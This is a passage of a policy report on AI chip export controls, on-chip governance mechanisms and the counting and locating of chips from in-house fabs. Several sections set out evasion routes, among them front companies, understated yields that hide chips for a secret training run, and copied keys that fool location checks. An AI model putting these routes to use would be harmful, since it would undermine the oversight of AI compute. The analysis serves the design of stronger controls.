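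It can also be unclear which companies in a group are approved. BIS listed Alphabet and not Google, which designs the company's AI chips, so it presumably meant a parent's approval to cover subsidiaries. It also listed "Mitsubishi Group", so it can name a whole group. But Tesla's approval does not obviously extend to SpaceX, which is not a Tesla subsidiary. This could matter at Terafab, depending on which company owns the fab and which designs the chips. SpaceX could apply for approval itself, so this is more an administrative problem than a permanent obstacle.

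### A foundry with an unknown customer

The rule works best in the situation that prompted it. Suppose a young company in Singapore orders processor dies from TSMC at 7 nanometres and describes them as parts for video equipment. The process alone triggers the presumption, so TSMC does not have to decide whether the description is true. Either the customer needs approval or authorization, or someone other than the customer has to check the finished package.

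Under the original rule, the company could have used TSMC or an approved packager to assemble the chips and confirm that each package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule removes some of these options for unapproved designers in countries where AI chips need a licence, now including Singapore. The company is therefore more likely to have to apply for a licence, and officials would review the application before TSMC shipped anything.

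The original rule would probably have stopped Sophgo too. Because Sophgo is based in China, it could not have become an approved or authorized designer. To get the dies without a licence, it would have had to let TSMC or an approved packager assemble the final product and count the transistors. Bare dies would not have qualified, because nobody can confirm what the finished product contains until the die is packaged.

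The checks are weaker against a front company that obtains authorized status. Someone could register a design firm in Taiwan, hide its Chinese owner and supply false datasheets. The foundry would again be relying on paperwork, though it would have to ask more questions than it did in 2023, and BIS would receive the answers every quarter. A foundry that wants the order also has some incentive not to look too hard for a hidden owner, which is one reason a large penalty for TSMC would matter to other chipmakers.

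### An in-house fab that supplies its owner at home

If an American AI company made processors in Texas, packaged them there and installed them in its own data centre nearby, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule would not apply at any point. The presumption arises when a fabricator or packager exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The company would do none of these, so it would not matter whether it counts as a front-end fabricator.

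Moving production from Taiwan to the United States takes some transactions outside the rule, whether or not the chip designer owns the fab. If TSMC made the same chips at a US plant for a customer who used them there, for example, the presumption would not arise. In Taiwan, the foundry may have to apply the rule when it hands dies to a separate packager, even if the finished chips are going to the United States.

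The foundry rule exists to keep AI chips from China and other countries of concern, and a chip in the Texas data centre of the company that made it has not been diverted. It would therefore be misleading to call the lack of a check on in-house production a loophole. The missing check is a problem only if the government wants to know how many chips American AI companies have, or to limit what they do with them, which the rule was never meant to do. To do either, the government would need a duty that begins at production, such as a requirement that fabs report how many working dies they make, whoever receives them.

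Few companies would do every production step at home, and export controls would apply again to each step done abroad. If the Texas company sent dies to a packager in Malaysia, that would be an export. An approved designer could probably use the exception for chips that are still in production, which Morrison Foerster says the November rule retains. A company that was neither approved nor authorized could not use the exception and might need a licence. So a company such as OpenAI that built a fab without a packaging plant would have a good reason to seek approval and accept the inspections that come with it.

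Sending finished chips to the company's own data centre in Malaysia would also be an export. The November rule exempts chips going to American-owned companies in the five newly listed countries from the new licence requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. Here, an integrated company would have to tell the government something about its own use of chips, even with no outside customer.

The company could also rent out its computing power. The November rule requires a licence to send AI chips to data centres that the exporter knows will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million on the performance measure described above, equal to 2,500 chips that each just reach the limit of 4,800. But this control also applies only to an export, a re-export or a transfer abroad. On that wording, it would not cover chips that the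 company made and kept in the United States, even if their user was in Beijing.

### An in-house fab that sells spare capacity

Suppose the Texas company has more capacity than it needs and starts making chips for other designers. It is then a front-end fabricator on either definition, because it provides a fabrication service to another party. When it exports those customers' chips, it has the same duties as TSMC. It must presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless it can overcome the presumption in one of the permitted ways, and it must report any sales it makes to authorized designers. The owner's place on the approved-designer list wouldn't help an unknown customer, because the rule depends on who designed the chip.

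Selling spare capacity would therefore bring the fab back into the system legally, but a company used to supplying only itself might be bad at vetting customers. Bosch, the German engineering group, shows how this can happen. In June 2026, BIS fined it about $36 million over sensors and automotive software for Huawei and its affiliates. Bosch's German subsidiaries had used American-derived equipment in their own plants, which brought the products under US rules even though they were made in Germany. Miller & Chevalier report that, according to BIS, the company's small American compliance team lacked the expertise and resources to deal with a rule first introduced in 2020.

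The Bosch case shows that making a product in one's own plant gives no general exemption from US export controls, although it concerned a different rule and the products were not AI chips. It also suggests that officials should look closely at an in-house fab when it accepts its first outside customers, because until then the company may have had no reason to hire people who can recognise a front company.

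Sales within the United States would be harder to control. A front company could register in Texas, order dies and collect them there. The fab would not be exporting anything, so the presumption would not arise. Nor would it arise when the customer shipped the dies abroad, because it covers only fabricators and packagers. The customer would still need any required export licence, but a smuggler is unlikely to apply for one. The fab could still be liable under other export rules if it knew or had reason to suspect the customer's plan. An American foundry has the same weakness, so a new in-house fab would add one more place for a smuggler to try this.

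## Whether on-chip controls depend on who owns the fab

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule applies when a manufacturer or packager ships a chip. On-chip controls would keep working for as long as somebody used the chip, so it mostly doesn't matter which fab made it. Whether a chip has such a control, and what it can do, depends mainly on the company that designs the chip and signs its firmware, the low-level code that runs the hardware. Today that company rarely owns a fab. The fab's owner matters more when a regulator wants to check that the designer has done what it promised.

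### How the main proposals work

A usage counter limits how much computing a chip can do before its owner needs permission to do more. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version with thousands of small "security blocks" in each processor. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs to work, and holds an allowance that falls as the chip computes. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, and the licensing authority sends back a licence containing that number and the authority's digital signature. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry. Each renewal uses a new number, so the owner cannot reuse a licence. If the allowance reaches zero, the block disables the circuitry it controls and the chip stops working.

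According to Ansari, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects this estimate is too low, because makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting such small circuits takes extra space and power. A cheaper option would adapt the performance counters the H100 already has. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined owner, because firmware can access the counters, which were built for debugging.

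A time-limited licence works similarly but expires on a set date. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that licences could arrive by any channel, so the chip would not need an internet connection. Each licence could also specify the oldest firmware version it permits, so an owner who refused an update would eventually lose the use of the chip. With three-month licences, an owner could put off an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten this delay but make more work for data centres.

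The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which the British research funder ARIA commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a protected enclosure with a small separate computer called a guarantee processor. In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through this processor on their way in and out. It could log the chip's work, recompute a sample to check the log, and combine its results with those from other enclosures. It could then sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block work that broke a rule. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable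 the chip.

Much of the overhead depends on which data the guarantee processor has to encrypt. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, for an H100, encryption would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power for traffic to the wider network, about 3% for the fast links between neighbouring chips, and about 11% for all traffic to and from memory. This is one reason they favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card.

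All of these proposals need attestation, a way to show that a message came from a genuine chip running approved firmware. *ZTEE*, an essay on secure hardware from the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, describes the steps. When the machine starts, the root of trust examines the firmware and produces a report signed with the chip's secret key. An attestation service checks the signature against a database of keys collected during manufacture and issues a certificate if they match. The user has to trust that nobody in the supply chain kept a copy of the secret key and that the service does not issue false certificates.

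### How close they are to use

Ansari sorts 20 governance mechanisms by how much development they still need. Some appear at more than one level because their basic versions need less development than their secure ones.

| Readiness | Examples | Does the chip need a special feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls | No |
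| Near-term | Customer checks by cloud companies, chip registries, software location checks, attestation with existing commercial features | Only for some, and recent chips already have it |
| Needs research and development | On-chip usage counters, off-switches, FlexHEG, attestation that could withstand a hostile state | Yes |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties, limits on networking built into the chip | Yes |

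Ansari thinks a domestic regulator could do a lot with cloud records, customer checks and reporting rules. A treaty between rivals would rely much more on counters, off-switches and FlexHEG. So if the fab's owner can weaken on-chip controls, that would harm treaties more than domestic regulation.

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that on-chip mechanisms would take 5.5 to 8 years to develop and deploy, and Ansari cites their estimate. Petrie and Aarne use a different method and get a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for frontier AI. If chip designers started work in January 2027, the mechanisms would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, according to the 2024 estimate. Ansari expects the present concentration of chipmaking to end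 between 2032 and 2036, so even a prompt start might be too late.

Little of this exists as hardware. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated FlexHEG or Petrie's off-switch, or tested them against physical attack. A FlexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use, but it is a long way from a sealed processor that can enforce rules. Attestation is further along because cloud customers want it for their own security, but the early version of Nvidia's system that Petrie and Aarne describe worked on only one server at a time, while a frontier training run uses thousands of chips.

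Newer proposals are also mostly designs. The nearest thing to a commercial off-switch may be Intel On Demand, which Ansari mentions as a precedent for licensing. Customers pay to unlock features already built into a processor, so the basic idea of a chip that checks a licence is commercially viable. However, this does not show that such a check would withstand an owner with a strong reason to defeat it.

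### Who carries out each step

Seven steps determine whether a control works in the finished chip. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, covers most of them. The table assumes that the owner of an in-house fab also designs the chip.

| Step | What it determines | With an outside foundry | With an in-house fab |
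|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | Whether the control exists and what it can do | The designer, using some circuit blocks from other companies | The owner, probably using some of the same outside blocks |
| Masks | The exact pattern the fab will print, including any key fixed in the circuitry | The foundry or a mask shop, from the designer's layout file | The owner or a mask shop |
| Wafer fabrication | Whether the silicon matches the layout | The foundry | The owner |
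| Packaging | Whether any separate control chip is attached | The foundry or a packaging company | The owner or a packaging company |
| Testing | Whether faulty or altered chips are caught | The foundry, packager or a test company, following the designer's instructions | The owner or a test company |
| Key provisioning | Which secret key identifies each chip | The designer, or a manufacturer or tester following its procedure | The owner |
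| Firmware signing | Which firmware the chip will accept | The designer | The owner |

A designer that uses an outside foundry may also hire another company to turn its circuits into a layout, as HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* explains. Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. For a regulator, each additional company is another possible source of leaks or errors, but it may also be able to report what happened to the chip.

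Intel is an example of the last column. For its SGX and TDX security features, which isolate sensitive programs from the rest of a computer, Intel designs the processor, makes it and runs the attestation service. Flashbots objects that outsiders cannot audit the microcode, the lowest level of instructions, on which both features depend. Customers therefore have to trust Intel on several points that, for another chip, they could in principle check by comparing the accounts of two or three companies.

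### Why the designer matters more than the fab

Rekhi and colleagues rated the danger from different combinations of dishonest companies, using hidden malicious circuits as their example. They rated it 10 out of 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines circuits from several sources) all work together, 8 if the manufacturer is honest, and 6 if the designer is honest. A designer knows the chip well enough to hide something in it, while a manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, which is easier to notice.

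On this ranking, a dishonest designer poses most of the danger even when using an honest foundry. Bringing manufacture in-house raises the score from 8 to 10. The scores deserve little weight, because Rekhi and colleagues meant them only to put threats in order and were not studying companies that want to evade regulation. But the reasoning also applies to such companies, because a foundry cannot add a working off-switch to a design that lacks one and probably couldn't tell whether a complicated control had a subtle flaw.

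Firmware gives the designer even more influence. A modern AI chip will normally run only firmware with the right signature. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a firmware update could make some existing chips require a periodic licence. The update would not involve a fab, so it would not matter whether TSMC or the chip's owner had manufactured them. But it would need substantial help from the chip's designer. Some parts on the same circuit board come from other manufacturers, which sign their own firmware and might offer a way round an uncooperative designer.

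The growing number of companies that design their own AI chips is a problem for regulators even if TSMC makes every chip. Petrie and Aarne expect an integrated control to take years of preparation for each type of chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists the variety of chip designs as an unsolved problem. A regulator supervising five designers must examine five versions of the control and monitor five companies' firmware, whether or not one of those companies builds a fab.

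The foundry can still be a useful place to enforce a rule. A government could forbid TSMC to make any AI chip without an approved control, which would put pressure on every designer that depends on TSMC. This would work best if the control were a standard block of circuitry that TSMC could look for in each layout without needing to understand the rest of the chip. A government could give an in-house fab the same order, but the fab would be checking its own company's design.

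### What is lost when the owner makes the chip

An inspector who takes a chip from a data centre to check whether its off-switch is genuine needs something to compare it with. Comparing it with other chips from the same production run would reveal whether it differed from the rest, but not whether they all shared a fault. To find a shared fault, she needs a trustworthy copy of the design.

If TSMC made the chip, an inspector has at least two sources for its design, the designer's original files and the layout and masks TSMC used. If the designer gave the inspector a false version, TSMC's copy could expose the difference. TSMC or a test company may also have records of how many chips received keys. An in-house manufacturer can supply all of these records itself, so they will naturally match. If it uses an outside mask shop or packager, that company would have some independent evidence, though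 probably not enough to reconstruct the whole design.

This advantage of an outside foundry is real but limited. TSMC keeps its records to run its business, and no current rule requires it to compare finished chips with an approved governance design. A regulator would first need legal power to obtain the files, and then engineers to interpret them.

An in-house fab also changes how a commercial company could cheat. Ansari divides adversaries into commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states. Ansari puts companies in the mildest category because they would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or in the rules, and associates tampering during design or manufacture with states. A company that designs and manufactures its own chips would have access to both stages, though it would still have far more to lose than a state from being caught, and many more employees who might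 report it.

Petrie and Aarne think the risk of whistleblowers would force a company to limit any such scheme to a few trusted people. Their own example, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, is a reason for some caution about that claim, because dozens of employees took part in changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. Volkswagen is a fair comparison for an AI company with a fab, since it also made the product that regulators were trying to measure.

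An in-house fab could make inspection easier in one respect. Foundries treat the details of their production processes as trade secrets. Flashbots explains that foundries' non-disclosure agreements also prevent designers from publishing finished layouts, which would reveal some of those details. A company that developed its own process could show inspectors both the layout and the process data without a foundry's permission. It might still need permission from the companies that licensed circuit blocks to it, and a regulator would gain little if the company chose not to share the files.

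### What could replace the foundry's records

One answer is to make the control separately from the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that different companies could design and manufacture the guarantee processor and its enclosure. An AI company with a fab could then make its own AI chips but be required to buy guarantee processors from an approved supplier. They also suggest using processors from several manufacturers, giving each the same task and following the majority if they disagree. However, one compromised processor might be enough to sabotage the chip's normal work.

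A guarantee processor on the same die as the AI chip is harder to bypass or leave out, because the same masks print both. One on a separate chip is easier for outsiders to inspect and could be added to many kinds of chip, but it is also easier to disconnect. Petrie's security blocks are integrated even further, into the main processor itself. They use standard components, so an in-house fab could make them as well as TSMC could, but no independent supplier could provide them because they are part of the processor. In-house production therefore strengthens the case for FlexHEG more than the case for embedded off-switches, at least where the regulator does not trust the fab's owner.

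Publishing the design of the root of trust would help with either approach. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs that engineers could adapt. Anyone could study the circuit for flaws, and inspectors could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. But most open projects keep the final layout closed because they need a foundry's process. The most advanced process Flashbots identifies with openly available data is 130 nanometres, decades behind the processes used for AI chips. Scans are also less reliable on the newest chips because their features are so small. A simple guarantee processor made on an older process might be easier to verify, but it would also need to be fast enough.

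If the scans worked, inspectors could look for chips without a genuine control by scanning a random sample. If 1% of a company's chips lacked one, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such chip. If only 0.1% lacked one, inspectors would need to scan about 3,000 for the same chance. They would also have to draw the sample from everything the fab had made, which requires an honest count of its output. Inspectors could find a fault present in every chip with a much smaller sample, but they would miss it if their reference copy had the same fault.

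*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It proposes neutral verification bodies, with the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do most harm. This would suit an in-house fab well, because a neutral body could hold the reference files that an outside foundry would otherwise hold. The body would need access from the design stage, since a fault built into the silicon cannot be patched later.

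The secret keys are a more manageable problem. A company that generates keys outside its chips and then loads them in can keep copies. Flashbots would have each chip generate its own key, ideally after it reaches the person who will use or verify it, so that earlier handlers can't see the key. With an in-house fab, the maker and the user may be the same company, so an outside inspector should be present when the chip creates its key. The inspector could then add the matching public key to an independent register. Petrie and Aarne suggest that, for a treaty, each party monitoring production could publish its own register, and anyone could compare the registers.

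The key that signs licences is separate from the keys inside the chips, and the chipmaker never needs to hold it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, treats whoever holds that key as the real governing authority. The holder could be a regulator, an escrow agent, or a group whose members must approve licences together. This works the same way for any fab, but it does not help if the company has built a chip that ignores the licence.

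Regulators could also avoid relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that records a digital fingerprint of all the data passing in and out of a group of AI chips. Passive optical splitters let the verifying side observe components it doesn't trust, and the design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. If this works, it would matter much less who made the chips. But the equipment only helps regulators find out what happened, so a government that wanted to stop a chip remotely would still need a control inside it.

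None of these replacements will appear unless somebody requires them. The most direct solution is a law that applies to the chip, whoever makes it. The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in May 2025 would have required security mechanisms before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The committee version that Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Department a year to impose a requirement and limits that requirement to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. This limit would probably exclude off-switches and FlexHEG.

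Both versions would treat an exported chip from an in-house fab like one from TSMC. A law that also covered chips used domestically would have to apply when the chip was made or when the company installed it in a data centre. It would also need to name someone other than the fab's owner to inspect the design and the keys.

### Whether an integrated company would act faster

Aguirre's suggestion that integrated companies might adopt on-chip controls faster has some indirect support. Petrie and Aarne say that help from chip designers could greatly speed up FlexHEG's development. They think an outside group could develop a version without that help for $10 million to $100 million, but would still need designers or data-centre operators to cooperate in deploying it. Deployment might take 2 to 4 years if FlexHEG proved easy to integrate; otherwise, everyone would have to wait for designers to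 include it in new chips. An integrated company would need less outside help.

But most of that advantage doesn't require owning a fab. Amazon already puts its own network cards into servers built around Nvidia's processors, and uses a similar card, Nitro, to isolate its customers from one another. It can do this because it runs the data centres. Nvidia added a root of trust to the H100, which TSMC manufactures. Intel does own fabs and has offered attestation through SGX for years, but researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in SGX.

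Owning a fab could spare an AI company some negotiation over masks, testing and key provisioning, and might let its engineers try a new circuit sooner. That would shorten only a small part of the 3.7 to 7.9 years Petrie and Aarne estimate. Most of that time goes on redesigning chips and waiting for old ones to become obsolete. An AI company that wanted to move quickly could start now with the chips it designs and the data centres it runs, and leave the manufacturing to TSMC.

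## Whether chips from many fabs could be counted and located

For on-chip controls to work across a whole industry, a regulator would need a list of the chips that exist, because inspectors cannot check the off-switch in a chip they don't know about. Keeping that list involves counting chips as fabs make them and then finding out where they go. Public debate in the United States is mostly about where chips go, because of smuggling. But location checks can only cover chips already on the list, so any error in the count also affects those checks.

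An in-house fab makes counting harder, because one company keeps all the records. It makes locating somewhat easier, because fewer chips change hands.

### How a small error in yield hides a lot of chips

Take a large fab that makes nothing but AI chips. The figures here are illustrative round numbers and do not describe a real plant.

A wafer 300 mm across has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 88 dies of 800 square millimetres if none of it went to waste. A standard approximation subtracts about 24 because rectangular dies don't fit neatly inside a round edge, which leaves 64. At a yield of 60%, about 38 of those work. With two dies in each package, one wafer gives about 19 AI chips, so a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month would make about 1.9 million chips a month. For comparison, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites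 an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024.

Now suppose the fab tells the regulator that its yield is 57%. It would report making 1.824 million chips a month, leaving 96,000, or 5% of its actual output, uncounted. Barnett estimated that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 processors, so a single month's undercount might be enough for a secret training run. After a year, the gap would be about 1.15 million chips.

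A yield of 57% would not look suspicious, because yields rise as engineers learn a process, drop when they introduce a new design, and differ from one wafer to the next. The definition of a working die is also open to some argument. Designers often switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest as a slower product, so a company could report a die as defective even though it was still usable for training. A regulator would have to define "working die" before counting anything.

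The fab could instead lie about how many wafers it started, but that is harder because it would have to hide its purchases of blank wafers and chemicals and its use of the machines. If it lies only about yield, it can report everything up to the final tests truthfully.

### Why two companies give a better count than one

An inspector can check a foundry's invoices against its customer's receipts, as tax inspectors do. Foundries usually charge by the wafer, so these records mainly confirm the number of wafers. A testing or packaging company later counts the good dies and bills for its work, so its records show the yield. A designer that wanted to understate the yield would need that company to understate it too.

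Two companies can defeat this check by agreeing on a false figure, and matching records do not show who will use the chips, as TSMC's sales to Sophgo demonstrated. The check is also mostly potential for now, because the Foundry Due Diligence Rule gives BIS regular figures only for authorized designers' orders, which leaves out Nvidia and the other approved companies.

With an in-house fab, the only figures left are the company's own. These are probably very accurate, since the company loses money if it doesn't know its yield. But the same managers decide what goes into both the production database and the report to the regulator.

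### What could stand in for the missing records

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* grades measures by how ready the technology is. Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors gets the top grade, which means there are no technological hurdles. Inspecting fabs gets the middle grade, which means significant effort is still needed. The paper also suggests monitoring a fab's electricity, but only to confirm that the fab has shut down. Verifying that a fab makes no chips is much easier than verifying that it makes 1.82 million rather than 1.92 million.

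Baker and colleagues focus on how states could check what chips are doing in data centres, but several of their methods would also apply to a fab.

Inspectors could check a company's count of finished chips against its memory purchases. If each package takes eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the 96,000 uncounted chips would need an extra 768,000 stacks a month, which would appear on the memory supplier's invoices. The company might say that it ruined those stacks during assembly or put them in storage, so inspectors would have to ask to see them. A company that makes its own memory would have no such invoices.

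**Counts from an outside packager** are better still, because it handles every die and every finished chip. This evidence disappears if the company does its own packaging. Inspectors could then check its purchases of package substrates, the small circuit boards that hold the dies, since these usually come from specialist suppliers.

Lithography machines log how many wafers they expose, but not how many of the resulting chips work. Test machines log whether each die passed, which is what the regulator wants to know, but the fab owns these machines and could alter the logs. A sealed recorder that copied each result as the machine produced it would make the results harder to alter.

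A fab's total electricity use is hard to fake, but it cannot settle a dispute about yield, because a defective die takes as much power to make as a good one.

Resident inspectors could test dies themselves. Suppose they picked 150 wafers at random, and individual wafers typically differed from the fab's average yield by 10 percentage points. The sample's average would usually fall within about 1.6 points of the fab's true average, close enough to detect that a fab had misreported its yield by three points. The inspectors would have to choose the wafers themselves and control the test equipment. Governments already station inspectors in some private plants. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses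 cannot operate without government inspectors on site.

| Evidence | What it shows | Does it survive in-house memory and packaging? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory purchases | An upper limit on finished chips | Not if memory is in-house |
| Packager's counts | Dies received and chips finished | Not if packaging is in-house; substrate purchases may partly replace them |
| Lithography logs | Wafers processed | Yes, but the fab's owner holds them |
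| Test-machine logs | Dies that work | Yes, but the fab's owner holds them |
| Electricity use | Whether the fab is running, and roughly how hard | Yes, but it says nothing about yield |
| Resident inspectors | Dies that work, if they can run their own tests | Yes, if the law gives them access |

How far the integration goes therefore matters a great deal. If a company owns a fab but buys memory and sends its dies out for packaging, the regulator still has two decent outside counts of its finished chips. If the company brings both steps in-house, the regulator loses both counts and depends almost entirely on what it can see inside the plant.

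Employees could also provide evidence. One person with experience of hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing the masks for an existing chip leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of approval, which means many people would know about it. Falsifying a yield figure might need fewer accomplices, because someone could change it in the report and leave the real figure in the factory's systems. But a large part of a fab's staff works daily on raising the yield, so many of them would know the true figure, and a protected channel for whistleblowers would let them report it.

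### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar problem counting nuclear material. For each nuclear plant, it starts with the material present at the beginning of a period, adds what arrived, subtracts what left, and compares the result with what is there at the end. It calls any difference "material unaccounted for" and has to decide whether the cause was measurement error or theft.

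A fab's balance would start with the number of dies printed, 6.4 million a month in the example. Each one should end up as a good die, scrap or unfinished work. Suppose the true yield is 60% but the company claims 57%. The fab would produce 2.56 million scrap dies, while the claim implies 2.752 million, so the scrap bins should be 192,000 dies short. This would expose the lie if somebody counted the scrap and checked that the company had not added dead dies from elsewhere. Giving every die, including those that fail, an identity based on its wafer number and its position on the wafer would help, because the register would then start before anyone knows the yield.

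Chips are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material, because dies are separate objects that a machine can count exactly. Plutonium moves through a reprocessing plant in liquid form, and inspectors can only measure it with some error. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb.

Dies are also small, and working ones look like defective ones. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors outside former missile factories could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to hold a missile. The 192,000 missing dies would weigh less than 300 kg, so one van could carry them. Checking vehicles at the gate would therefore do little good, and inspectors would need to be inside, watching the test machines and the scrap.

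The IAEA relies heavily on equipment for this, including more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals. Ansari argues that governance hardware, like the IAEA's equipment, should make tampering evident afterwards, since making it impossible is unrealistic. A sealed recorder on a test machine could plausibly do this, and it is a much simpler device than a tamper-proof AI chip.

The number of fabs is a smaller obstacle than it first seems. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and even a large expansion of advanced chipmaking would probably not create that many fabs. Barnett is right that more sites would make tracking harder, because monitoring each one requires staff, equipment and someone who understands its process. Small counting errors by honest fabs would partly cancel out, but deliberate undercounts would not, and those depend on what each owner wants to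 hide.

New fabs may be easier to monitor than old ones. The IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect, and it checks them during construction for hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centres. A company still designing a fab could route all its dies past a few counting points, which would be expensive to do in a plant that already runs around the clock.

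The draft treaty would give the owner a reason to agree by halting AI chip production at any plant where tracking is not feasible. It would also allow its governing council to cap annual production, so that no country could build up enough capacity to race ahead after withdrawing. Under a cap, accurate yield reporting would matter much more than it does today, because a company at its limit could hide extra chips by reporting a lower yield than it achieved.

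### Finding chips after they leave the fab

The draft treaty would have each country update its chip register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so a country couldn't account for missing chips by saying they had broken. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and they suggest that small users could be exempt.

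The natural time to register a chip is when it is sold. But a company that makes chips for its own use never sells them, so a register that covered in-house fabs would have to record chips when they are tested or when they enter a data centre.

Several methods can then check that a chip is at its registered location. In a signal-timing check, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because light travels about 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

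A smuggler can delay the chip's reply, which only makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner. The method is less useful near a border, where a chip on either side might answer in time. Every millisecond the chip spends preparing its answer also adds 150 km to the possible distance. A more serious weakness is that someone could copy the key to another device, so that a device in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. With an in-house fab, the company that loads the keys may also want to mislead the regulator, which is another reason for an inspector to be present when each chip generates its key.

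Audits are simpler. An auditor picks serial numbers from the register and asks to see the chips. If 5% of a data centre's registered chips had gone missing, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The auditor has to arrive with little warning, or the owner can borrow chips from another site. Auditors also can't visit some places, such as orbit, where some companies hope to put AI chips.

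The cheapest method is a certified inventory, in which the company that runs the data centre periodically declares that all its chips are still there. Without audits, this relies on the company's word, which is reasonable when the company has a good record and a lot to lose. Occasional audits make the declarations much more credible.

None of these methods would find the 96,000 chips in the example. They were never on the register, so no server sends them a signal and no auditor asks to see them. An auditor could check every serial number on the register and find nothing wrong, even though 5% of the fab's output was missing from it.

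Governments would then have to find the data centre. According to the draft treaty's commentary, intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but detection is uncertain at 1,000 and may be quite difficult below 100. If the uncounted chips were all in one building and drew a kilowatt each, they would use 96 megawatts before cooling, and someone would probably notice. If they were spread over a hundred sites, they might stay hidden but would be harder to use together.

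### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the most advanced attempt to put location checks into American law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 with no sign of a partisan split, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a 42–0 vote.

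By July, the Senate was preparing to fold the Act and two other chip measures into its version of the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The Chinese embassy objected that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval the three measures needed, and that negotiators might release the full defence package within days. As of 5 December, the Act is not law.

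The bill's final wording may differ from the committee's version. Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed a revised text in June as an amendment to the House defence bill. Both versions would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. This could be an on-site audit, a certified inventory, a signal-timing check or something else that Commerce considers reliable.

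The June text, Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is less strict in places than the committee's version. The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, requires checks "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires them only as far as they fit recommendations that Commerce will make. The June text would allow Commerce to set up a system for reporting chips that fail a check, which the committee's version would require. The amendment also specifies that it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It would let Commerce waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

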